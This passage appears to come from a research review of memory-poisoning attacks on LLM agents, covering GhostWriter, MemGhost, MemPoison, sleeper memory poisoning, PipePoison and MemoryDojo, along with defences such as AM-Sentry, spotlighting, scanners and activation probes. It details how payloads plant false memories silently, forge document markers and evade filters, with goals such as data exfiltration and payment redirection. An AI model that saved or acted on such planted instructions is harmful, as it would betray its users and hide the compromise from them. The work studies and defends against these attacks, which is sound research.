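Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems from the research literature, which they adapted to office work. They ran each system with four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash. On average, the payload was saved to memory about 98% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform a message before saving it, lost the payload in any run. With the GPT and DeepSeek models, the agents retrieved the planted record about 94% of the time.

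The agents acted on the false memory less often, in about 60% of cases on average. ExpeL was the least vulnerable, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past sequences of actions as examples to learn from, which Torres and colleagues think leads its model to give stored claims less authority. MemoryOS with Llama also had a low rate, 42%, but partly because it struggled to carry out the user's request.

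The email's tone greatly affected whether a filter caught it. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two versions, one with firm instructions and one with polite requests or plain false statements. PromptArmor, the model-based filter that Dash and colleagues had found most accurate, detected 85% of the firm versions and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter, a model trained to remove injections, detected none of the attacks in either version.

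Sunil and colleagues' objection to MINJA applies here too. Each agent's memory came from a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations, so there were few genuine records to retrieve instead of a planted one. A real user's store might contain hundreds of genuine messages about the same client. The write rate would probably stay high, since these systems saved almost everything, but the retrieval rate might fall.

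### AM-Sentry and its cost

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which checks each record before the agent saves it and can check it again at retrieval. The saving policy has three levels. At the first, a model simply decides whether a record will be useful. At the second, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r$$

$$V = t(1 - o)$$

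Here $u$ is how useful the record would be and $r$ is how reliable it seems. The type score $t$ runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and $o$ runs from 0 for an unknown origin to 1 for the user's own statement. The agent saves the record only if its usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

An instruction in an untrusted email has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so $V$ is 0.8 and the policy rejects it. But a fact has $t = 0$, so $V$ is zero whoever sent it. If an unknown sender supplies a new bank account number for the printing supplier, and the model classes this as an essential fact, $U$ is at least 0.6 even with a reliability score of zero, so the agent would save the number.

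The third level is better suited to such cases. One model scores the record on a seven-point checklist, and a bad score on whether the record could change the agent's behaviour is enough for rejection. A second model then looks for signs that the message manipulated the first. This let through about 15% of the poisoned records on average with the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but 77% with Llama, which handled the checklist poorly. Once Torres and colleagues added the check at retrieval, overall attack success fell below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

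The agents lost little usefulness in most of the tests, which required them to recall facts from the simulated week and do tasks based on them. On A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, the stricter settings lowered a score for agreement with the correct answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tool use stayed about as accurate as before. ExpeL lost more as the policy became stricter. Llama tended to block legitimate memories along with the poisoned ones.

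The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry, and Torres and colleagues say they chose its weights by intuition. Given how badly other defences have done against adaptive attacks, 12% is probably a best case. Any defence that has a model judge each record also depends on the model judging correctly. *ZoneClaw* (2026), which proposes dividing an agent's memory into zones, gives the example of an email posing as an IT department notice about copying outgoing mail. Watcher, an existing defence, checked the record and approved it. By following the remembered rule, the agent could then add the attacker as a recipient of the user's emails.

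### One email and no second attempt

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses, what is in its memory or when it will read the email. The attack, MemGhost, counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, its reply gives the user no sign of this, and the memory changes the agent's behaviour in a later session.

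An attacker who can't practise on the victim's agent can use an imitation instead. Zhang and colleagues built a simple copy of a personal agent and trained a small language model to write emails that plant false memories in it. The model earned a higher reward when the false memory ended up in a file the agent always loads, and when the agent's reply didn't mention it. After training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in a single attempt.

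Zhang and colleagues inserted each of 200 false memories directly into the memory of OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour, using 52 for training and the other 56 to test the attack. The attack emails arrived through a real mail server, among harmless messages. In some tests the agent checked the inbox in the background on a schedule, and in others the user asked it to summarise new mail.

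| Agent | Full success, background check | Full success, user asks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% (49 of 56) | 75.0% (42 of 56) |
| Claude Code SDK agent with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% (40 of 56) | 48.2% (27 of 56) |

These rates cover only false memories that had already worked when placed directly in the store. Counting the 92 discarded memories as failures would lower the 87.5% to about 47%, which is still high for one email from a stranger. The experiment also starts with the message already in the inbox, so it doesn't measure how many such messages a spam filter would stop.

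MemGhost's lower rates aren't directly comparable with GhostWriter's 98%, which covers only the first step. On that step, MemGhost reached 96.4% with GPT-5.4 in the background. OpenClaw also saves only what its model selects, whereas most of the systems that Torres and colleagues tested kept nearly everything.

Five simpler attacks, which explicitly told the agent to save something silently, never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. These results don't show that an attacker needs a specially trained model, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try polite, hand-written emails like the ones in GhostWriter, which might have done better than blunt commands.

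Existing defences gave limited protection. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of the emails. AgentDoG, which audits everything the agent does, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.38% on the Claude agent.

A much simpler measure was better at exposing the attack. When the user also asked the agent to describe what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the reply and then delete the record. The request also can't help with background checks that produce no visible reply.

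### Memory writers that select what to keep

Many commercial memory systems change a message before saving it. A memory writer such as Mem0's picks out the facts that seem important, splits them into separate records and rewords them. This can break an attack that relies on a trigger phrase, because the writer may drop the phrase as noise, store it apart from the payload, or reword it so that it no longer matches the later request.

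Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, designed an attack to survive this treatment. (A different attack paper, from July 2026, has the same name.) Their method has three parts:

- They put the trigger and the payload in one sentence in which each depends on the other, so the writer tends to keep both as a single fact.
- They make the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually leave names alone when they reword a text.
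- They use an embedding model, the kind of model behind similarity search, to find a name that makes texts containing it score as very similar to each other and unlike ordinary ones. A later request with that name then retrieves the poisoned record, and other requests rarely do.

The researchers tested this on a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 harmless records in memory. A single poisoned record produced attack success rates of 91% to 95% with Mem0, and 77% to 90% with two other selective systems, A-Mem and LangMem. So a large store of genuine records, which had weakened MINJA, gave little protection against a trigger designed to stand out from them. Without the linking sentence, the attack on Mem0 failed completely.

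Wang and colleagues also ran their own versions of the older attacks on Mem0. AgentPoison succeeded at most 2% of the time and MINJA at most 14%. Neither attack was built for this kind of memory. AgentPoison assumes the attacker has direct access to the store, and MINJA depends on the agent keeping a whole chain of reasoning, which Mem0 tends to break up. Still, the results suggest that MINJA's original success rates are weak evidence of how well it works against assistants that select what to store.

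Defences based on the wording of a record had mixed results. MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time when another model paraphrased records and requests. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability reduced the success rate to 40% at its strictest setting. But that setting also removed many genuine records, and the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%, from 86% at the loosest setting.

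Which model wrote the memories mattered more. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from memories that a separate system had written, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In HERMES, where Claude also decided what to save, it stored 20% of the poisoned statements and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. GPT-5.4 in the same role stored 83%, and the attack succeeded 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to save than when it uses an existing memory. The HERMES test used a harmful medical recommendation, which a cautious model has good reason to reject. The same model might not flag a false bank account as suspicious.

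MemPoison needs less access to the store than AgentPoison, but it still needs the trigger in a later request. On a shared agent, the attacker could wait for a colleague to use the trigger name, or hide it in a document that the colleague asks the agent to summarise. Wang and colleagues also suggest planting the original poison through a web page or an email, but in their HERMES test they typed it into the chat. GhostWriter and MemGhost don't need a trigger, because an ordinary request on the right subject is enough to bring the false memory back.

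## An experiment on delayed attacks: writing, retrieving and using a false memory

The studies of MINJA, GhostWriter, MemGhost and MemPoison used different agents and counted success in different ways, so it is hard to tell from them where an attack on memory usually fails. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately. They attacked six models with the same set of false memories and recorded how often an assistant saved one, how often the software retrieved it in a later session, and how often the assistant then acted on it. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory has no effect until the user makes a relevant request.

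### The attacker's position and aim

The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. He doesn't know the model's weights, the system prompt, how the software writes and retrieves memories, or what is already in the memory store. He can't read or edit the store, and he takes no part in the later conversation.

Three things have to happen for the attack to succeed. The assistant must save the false memory while it processes the document. The software must bring that memory into the context window of a later session, and the model must then behave as the attacker intended. Pulipaka and colleagues give each condition an indicator, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for the payload template $P$ with the highest average product:

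$$\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{d,\,m,\,U'}\left[I_{\text{write}} \cdot I_{\text{retrieve}} \cdot I_{\text{use}}\right]$$

The average runs over documents $d$, false memories $m$ and later requests $U'$. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a memory that the assistant saves perfectly but never retrieves counts as a failure. Because the average covers many documents and memories, a single template has to work for all of them. An attacker could write the template once, then fill in a brand preference for one victim and a bank account for another.

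### A payload that can be reused

The researchers used language models to search for the template. Kimi-K2.5 proposed a payload, and the software added it to three documents at a time. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, stood in for the victim's assistant. When an attempt failed, Kimi-K2.5 suggested why, for example because the assistant had treated the payload as part of an untrusted document, and used these comments to write the next version.

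This produced 30 candidates that worked well on the stand-in. The researchers tried them on Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried the ten best on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the best one. The main tests used different documents and false memories from those in the search.

The winning template is short, with a forged end-of-document marker, a request to save the false memory that reads as if the user had typed it, and an instruction to carry on with the document. In a separate test of 20 variations in structure and wording, the forged marker made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 saved the memory in 54.7% of attempts with the marker and a closing line, and in 55.3% with neither.

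The models saved memories far more often when the request was direct. GPT-5.4 saved 97.5% of the memories when the payload contained an explicit request to save them, 72.5% when it contained a more conversational request to remember, and 8.3% when it contained only a hint. For Kimi-K2.6, the rate fell from 95.8% to 3.3%. This fits Ye and colleagues' findings on role markers.

It also limits the trade newsletter example. When the model decides what to save, a sentence that merely mentions a supplier's new bank account will probably not get into memory. GhostWriter's plain false statements did get in, but most memory systems in that study kept nearly everything they received.

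A saved memory must also resemble the user's later request, or similarity search won't return it. The attacker therefore rewords the false memory before putting it in the template. He lists $n$ requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that the user might plausibly make on the subject, and looks for the rewording $\tilde{m}$ with the highest average similarity to them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sim}\big(e(\tilde{m}),\, e(q_i)\big)$$

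Here $e$ turns a text into the list of numbers used in similarity search, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how close two such lists are. GPT-5.4-mini generated up to 100 paraphrases of each false memory, and another model rejected those that changed the meaning. The best paraphrases often sounded like requests. For example, a memory that the user prefers offer letters without a clause on protective equipment became a first-person request for a finished hiring packet with that section cut from the letter and the supporting paperwork.

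### How the tests worked

The main test of the writing step used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court rulings, emails, computer code and company filings. Each document came with a realistic user question about its contents. In half the pairs, the assistant already had some genuine memories.

In 500 pairs, the attacker had a behaviour goal, which was to affect what the assistant would say. Examples included loyalty to a brand, a political belief and an invented personal fact such as a large debt. The other 200 pairs had action goals, which were to affect what an agent would do, such as sending backups to an attacker's server or raising the number of failed logins that triggers an alarm from 5 to 50.

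The six models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The researchers tested each with two kinds of memory writer. In one, the model called a memory tool. In the other, a separate manager with instructions adapted from Mem0 read the user's question and the assistant's reply, then chose what to keep. This manager never saw the document, so the attack could work only if the assistant repeated the false claim in its reply. The researchers therefore used a different payload, which got the assistant to confirm the claim.

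They then tested 400 of the goals, 200 of each kind, in new sessions without the document. They used conversations of three to six user messages for behaviour goals, and tasks in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw for action goals. Half the sessions were related to the subject of the false memory. For example, if the memory gave a false bank account for the printing supplier, a request to pay the supplier's invoice would be related, but a request to tidy up meeting notes would not.

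The researchers ran the later sessions whether or not the attack had planted the memory, because Sonnet 4.6 saved so few action goals that there would otherwise have been almost nothing to test. They asked each model directly to save every false memory and used its paraphrase in the later session. If a model refused, they used another model's paraphrase. Even when the user seemed to be asking directly, Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5% of the action goals. This method gives equal samples for all the models, but the retrieval and use rates in the main results apply only after an attack has put a memory into the store.

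### Write rates

| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes | Behaviour goals, manager writes | Action goals, model writes | Action goals, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
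| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Every model saved behaviour goals more readily than action goals when it controlled the memory tool. A false brand preference looks like something a user might want an assistant to know, while an instruction to upload private files looks more suspicious. The models were least likely to save goals that involved stealing data or running a downloaded program.

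For some models, an attacker wouldn't need the search. The researchers also tried an older attack, a fake customer review containing a request to update the reader's profile. It planted 62.4% of the behaviour goals in Gemini, 62.8% in Kimi and 79.0% in DeepSeek, but at most 4.2% in the two GPT models and none in Sonnet 4.6.

A separate manager lowered the write rate for every model, because the attack had to get past two models instead of one. The protection varied by manager. When five managers were given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored 24.3% of the false memories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive, stored 63.8%. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a company with a more cautious manager might see much lower rates than those in the table.

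Models often didn't tell users about a failed attack. When no memory was saved, Sonnet 4.6 openly refused the hidden request in 41.9% of cases for behaviour goals and 61.2% for action goals. The other models usually answered the user's question without mentioning the payload, and GPT-5.4 openly refused in about 3% of these cases. A user who gets no warning may well give the same document to another assistant.

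### Live products and the software around the model

These rates come from reconstructions of each company's software, based partly on leaked system prompts. To check the reconstructions, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks by hand on each of four live products. The attacks planted the memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory that did not then appear in the user's list of memories.

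The 24 successes on Claude are consistent with its low write rate for action goals, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked on the same model in the reconstruction. They expected nearly all of them to work again. The result is good evidence that the reconstructions of ChatGPT and Claude were accurate, but it doesn't mean that 96% of attacks on those products would succeed. It also covers only whether a memory was saved, not whether it was later used.

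The researchers also tested how much of a model's resistance came from the surrounding software. They ran three models in imitations of each other's products, which changed the system prompt, the memory tool, the position of stored memories and the format of uploaded documents. Each percentage below is the write rate over 100 attempts, half with behaviour goals and half with action goals.

| Model | ChatGPT-style software | Claude-style software | Gemini-style software |
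|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory in software imitating ChatGPT, its own product, and almost none in the other two imitations. Much of its weakness in the main test therefore came from the software. Sonnet 4.6 was much less resistant in the ChatGPT imitation, where it saved 98% of the behaviour goals. But it saved only 56% of the action goals there, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5, so some of its caution about actions seems to come from the model itself.

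The researchers changed everything in the software at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part matters. ChatGPT-style software presents a document as raw text, while Claude-style software puts it inside tags and warns the model that stored memories may be malicious. Either difference might explain the gap. The payload also contained the word "bio", the name of ChatGPT's memory tool, and an attacker who tuned it for Claude-style software might do better than 3% against GPT-5.5. Still, a developer who builds a product on one of these models can't rely on a write rate measured in different software.

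### Retrieval and use in later sessions

The table gives the range across the six models. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose which memories to retrieve. The use rates cover sessions where the false memory was in the context window.

| Measure | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval rate, behaviour goals | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Retrieval rate, action goals | 94–98% | 13–18% |
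| Use rate, behaviour goals | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Use rate, action goals | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A false memory did most of its harm when the user brought up the subject of that memory. Pulipaka and colleagues say this is because such a memory closely resembles useful context. An agent that follows a user's recorded preference during a related task is using its memory as intended, and nothing in the task shows that the preference is fake. An instruction about offer letters is much easier to ignore when the user wants help with a holiday.

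Similarity search was less selective than GPT-OSS-20B because it always returned a fixed number of records. With 40 to 60 memories in the store and only five retrieved, it returned the action goals in 98% to 99% of unrelated sessions and the behaviour goals in 3% to 6%. The researchers attribute the difference to false work instructions resembling the tasks users give agents. A store full of genuine work instructions might keep more of the false ones from being retrieved, as genuine patient records did in tests of MINJA.

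The best-known result from this experiment is that poisoned memories cause the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases. This is the use rate for action goals, measured only for related requests and only once the memory has reached the model, so it isn't the chance that a poisoned document leads to harm. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the range inconsistently, as a share of successful injections in the abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, and as a retrieval rate in the paper's introduction. Across all 1,200 agent sessions, including those with unrelated requests, the use rate was 45.5%.

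The definition of use is also broad. An agent counted as using a memory if it attempted the action, claimed to have done it or clearly moved towards it, so some cases would have caused no damage. For behaviour goals, a single mild sign of influence was enough. Some of the mildest cases might have happened anyway, since an assistant helping someone choose a stand mixer could easily name KitchenAid without the false memory. But most of the influence was stronger. GPT-5.4 showed some influence in 42 of 200 conversations and strong influence in 32.

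### Multiplying the stages

The chance that a poisoned document leads to the intended behaviour is the write rate times the retrieval rate times the use rate. For Sonnet 4.6, with action goals and related requests, the separate measurements give

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.037$$

or about 3.7%. That is far below the 60% use rate for the same model, because Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the memory to begin with.

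The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives $0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.83$, or about 79%. But Pulipaka and colleagues also followed memories through all three stages, carrying forward only those the attack had planted, and no model reached 79%. That test covered five models but not DeepSeek. The table gives the write, retrieval and use rates, in that order, for related requests.

| Model | Behaviour goals | Action goals |
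|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41.0% | 81.0% × 90.1% × 86.3% = 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% × 95.0% × 61.1% = 58.0% | 79.0% × 98.7% × 83.3% = 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% × 87.5% × 82.5% = 52.0% | 3.0% × 100% × 100% = 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% × 96.7% × 83.1% = 73.9% | 65.0% × 96.9% × 95.2% = 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.0% × 94.9% × 73.4% = 69.0% | 83.0% × 97.6% × 81.5% = 66.0% |

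GPT-5.4's figure falls from 79% to 63% mainly because its write rate in this experiment is 81%, not 97%. The researchers don't explain the lower write rate. Both tests covered all 200 action goals, and the write rate for the unrelated half was 79%, so an unusually hard selection of goals can't be the reason. A weaker payload doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the write rate for the related half was only 85% even when the researchers counted a memory as written if any of their payloads had planted it. The 63% is probably the better estimate, since it comes from tracking the same memories from start to finish.

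Sonnet 4.6's 100% rates for retrieval and use are based on only three memories, so they are very weak evidence. For behaviour goals, the attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 52% of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 41%, even though Sonnet 4.6 saved far fewer of the memories. GPT-5.4 saved nearly all of them but used fewer than half of those it retrieved. Ranking the two models by write rate alone would therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4 is more vulnerable to these attacks.

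Selective retrieval gave little protection when the request was related to the false memory. Sonnet 4.6 saved 72 of the 100 false memories about behaviour, and used 53 of them when the software loaded all its memories into the context window. When GPT-OSS-20B chose which memories to retrieve, it left out nine of the false ones, but Sonnet 4.6 still used 52. Sonnet 4.6 would apparently have ignored most of those nine anyway.

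Selecting which memories to load gave more protection when the request was unrelated to the false memory. With selection, the full attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases for behaviour goals and 5% for action goals. Loading every memory raised these maximums to 5% and 11%. ChatGPT loads every memory, so a false work instruction stored there could occasionally affect an unrelated task.

### Added instructions and markers as defences

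The simplest defence the researchers tried was prompt hardening, which adds an instruction to the system prompt. Their short version told the model not to save anything based on outside content unless the user confirmed it. They then improved this instruction with GEPA, a program that tests an instruction on examples, has a model study the failures and rewrites the instruction accordingly. The improved version was nearly 2,000 characters long and explained how to distinguish the user's question from text in a document.

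Another defence, spotlighting, marks the document as untrusted. The software put a marker before and after the document, then added a reminder to treat any instructions inside it as data. The researchers also combined spotlighting with the short instruction.

They tested each defence with the original payload and with an adaptive one. They produced the adaptive payload by repeating the search with the defence switched on, so that the critic could explain how the defence had stopped each attempt. Against spotlighting, the search produced payloads that forged the defence's markers. The table gives write rates for behaviour goals when the model controlled the memory tool, with the original payload first and the adaptive one second.

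| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 96.8%, 93.2% | 94.6%, 90.4% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 89.4%, 96.6% |
| GEPA instruction | 0.0%, 2.6% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% |
| Spotlighting | 69.6%, 84.0% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% |
| Spotlighting and short instruction | 16.0%, 26.4% | 1.8%, 2.6% | 3.4%, 3.0% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

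Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 did much better. The short instruction alone reduced Gemini's write rate from 88.6% to zero, though Sonnet 4.6 still saved 21.0% of the original attacks. Every other defence kept both models' write rates at or near zero.

The GEPA instruction kept write rates low until an adaptive attack changed the payload. On Kimi-K2.6, the rate then rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. The 6.2% figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the researchers had tuned the instruction against the original payload and on Kimi-K2.5, the previous version of the same model. On DeepSeek, the adaptive attack raised the rate from 0.4% to 25.2% according to the paper's tables, although the text gives 21.8%.

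How well spotlighting protected Kimi-K2.6 seemed to depend on where the payload was in the document. With the adaptive payload at the end, the write rate was 3.2%. In a separate test on 100 documents, the researchers moved the payload to about a quarter of the way in, and Kimi-K2.6 saved 61% of the behaviour goals. A real attacker could make this change in seconds. GPT-5.5 saved no more than 8% wherever the payload was.

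These instructions had almost no effect on ordinary use. In 840 trials of the short instruction and the GEPA version, users directly asked the assistant to remember something, and it called its memory tool in all but one. None of these requests involved a document, however, so the trials didn't test whether a protected assistant would still save a deadline from an email when its user asked it to.

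### Document scanners and activation probes

A defence can also look for the payload before the assistant reads the document. The researchers used several small open models to check whether a document contained hidden instructions and to mark where those instructions started and ended. The software could then remove the payload and keep the rest.

The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the clean ones. It located the payload in 95.5% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the set of documents. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, missed 14.5% to 32.5% of the poisoned documents.

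These scores cover 20 fixed kinds of payload with fairly recognisable instructions, and nobody tuned them to avoid the scanner. Politely worded payloads might get past it, as most of GhostWriter's got past PromptArmor. A scanner may still suit an assistant whose model decides what to save, since a payload needs a fairly explicit request to work well there, and scanners are good at finding those. It would be a poor safeguard for a memory system that stores nearly everything, because an attacker can leave out the request.

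The researchers also tested activation probes, which are simple classifiers that examine the model's internal state instead of the document's wording. They trained the probes on the activations of six open models as the models processed 125 documents with and without a payload.

They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The best type of probe that used a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99. Moving the payload around the document defeated spotlighting on Kimi-K2.6, but it changed the probe's score by less than 0.005, so it might not work against probes.

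One of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B, never obeyed the payload in these tests, but probes on it still reached 0.98. A probe therefore seems to detect that a payload is present, whether or not the model obeys it. In principle, a company could scan documents with a probe on a small model that resists payloads before giving them to a larger one. A probe trained on one model can also be adapted to another. Probes transferred directly did barely better than chance, but after the researchers rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, most scores were between 0.74 and 0.85.

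A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise too many false alarms. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would produce about 100 false alarms for each poisoned document. The researchers also trained and tested the probes on a small set of documents and did not try an attack designed to evade detection.

None of these defences helps once a false memory has been stored. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test deletion, user review or records of each memory's source, and they leave these to later research.

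### Tuning all three stages together

In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Zang, Wang and colleagues argued that attackers were wrong to work on one stage at a time, because the changes made for each stage affect the same text. If an attacker rewords a false memory so that similarity search will find it, the rewording can weaken the part that the memory writer needs to keep. The memory writer may then paraphrase the text and remove the words that were meant to help with retrieval.

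They measured both effects with four existing attacks, including GhostWriter and the attack from "Hidden in Memory", on four memory systems. Rewording for retrieval reduced the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The software retrieved the poisoned text 93.1% of the time when the researchers placed it directly in the store, but 77.9% of the time when it went through the memory writer first. Tests that insert a false memory by hand may therefore overstate how often the software would retrieve an attacker's own text.

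Zang and colleagues designed an attack called PipePoison to deal with this. The attacker builds complete agents on his own computer and fills their memories with harmless records on the expected subject, so the false memory has to compete with them. He runs each version of the payload through writing, retrieval and use, and revises it, focusing mainly on the stage currently blocking it. He knows roughly what the victim will ask about but not the exact request, and he gets no feedback from the victim's agent.

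The attacker tunes one payload on several different agents at once, which makes it less likely to depend on a quirk of one memory system and helps it work on agents he has never seen. PipePoison beat the strongest earlier attack by 19.1 percentage points across 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system when the attacker's copy matched the victim's setup. It still led by 16 points when the victim's setup was entirely new.

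With eight defences, PipePoison succeeded between 41% and 66% of the time. An attack counted as a success only if it got through all three stages, so these rates indicate a more serious threat than use rates of the same size would. The agents were built on open-source frameworks such as LangGraph, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, where the software strongly affected the write rate.

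## One poisoned tool result followed through five memory systems

Pulipaka and colleagues tested each false memory in a single later session. A real agent would keep working for weeks and add to its memory after every finished task, so newer records might crowd out the false one or repeat it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one payload to one tool result, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and compared the results across five memory systems.

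### One payload, then ordinary work

Each run, which Yang and colleagues call a trajectory, is a sequence of sessions with one task per session. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection, and cover an office workspace, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In one workspace trajectory, the user first asks the agent to put a family reunion in the calendar using details from some emails, then to make a packing list for Hawaii from an existing document, and then to delete the largest file in the drive.

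Of the 155 trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and have 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix tasks from all four domains and have 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks, but the agent starts with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

The attacker controls a single tool result, usually in the first session, and does nothing after that. He has a fixed goal for each domain. He wants the agent to transfer $10 to his account in banking, recommend a particular hotel in travel, and send a certain email or direct message in the other two.

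When a session ends, the software gives the memory system a full record of it, including the tool results. Before the next session, the software places whatever the memory system retrieves in front of the user's new request. The agent doesn't have to choose to save anything, so the payload always reaches the memory writer. This makes the attacker's first step easier than with ChatGPT, where the model has to call a memory tool.

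### How the five systems store and recall

All five systems are open source. Memora comes from Microsoft, where several of the researchers behind *MemoryDojo* also work.

| System | What it stores after a session | What it returns for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | The session as a note, with labels and links to related notes | Up to 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The whole session as an "episode", plus the people and things in it and facts that relate them | Up to 10 of these facts |
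| Letta | A conversation history, an archive and some short "core" blocks | Every core block, plus up to 5 results from each search |
| Mem0 | Separate facts that a model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Extracted facts, with search cues and a link to the session they came from | About 10 facts at first, then more through links, with their source sessions |

A-MEM can also rewrite older notes when new material arrives. Memora's source sessions may be summaries or the original text, according to *MEMORA* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the system.

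### Persistence, propagation and reach

Poisoned content can come back in two ways. Yang and colleagues call one of them persistence, meaning that the agent retrieves the original record. For example, a memory system might store an emailed instruction to copy the user's invoices to an outside address, and the agent might retrieve that record while handling a later invoice.

If the agent obeys, the record of that session will show an invoice going to the outside address, and the memory system may store that record too. If the agent later retrieves it, the paper calls this propagation. A memory system can also propagate a poison without the agent obeying it, for example by rewriting a harmless old note to include the poison.

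They measure the effect on behaviour in two ways. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted in session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise. There are $N$ runs. Run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions, and the payload arrives in session $s_j$.

$$\text{reach per task} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t>s_j} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - s_j)}$$

$$\text{reach per trajectory} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{t>s_j} z_{j,t} \ge 1\Big]$$

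Reach per task is the share of all later tasks in which the attack succeeds, and reach per trajectory is the share of runs in which it succeeds at least once. Both exclude the session where the agent first reads the payload, so any success must come through memory.

### Results before and after tuning

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and as the model inside each memory system. The table covers the 93 single-domain trajectories. Each cell gives the result for an ordinary payload, then the result for one the researchers tuned to the memory system.

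| System | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Reach per task | Reach per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92%, 97.85% | 89.84%, 93.37% | 23.39%, 47.13% | 21.02%, 44.01% | 45.70%, 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 98.39%, 100% | 33.43%, 30.61% | 23.21%, 30.41% | 7.76%, 9.31% | 24.73%, 30.11% |
| Letta | 98.92%, 95.70% | 64.88%, 72.21% | 23.59%, 64.06% | 15.30%, 46.26% | 16.67%, 50.54% |
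| Mem0 | 60.75%, 77.42% | 56.70%, 71.65% | 13.93%, 29.33% | 7.90%, 21.02% | 14.52%, 39.78% |
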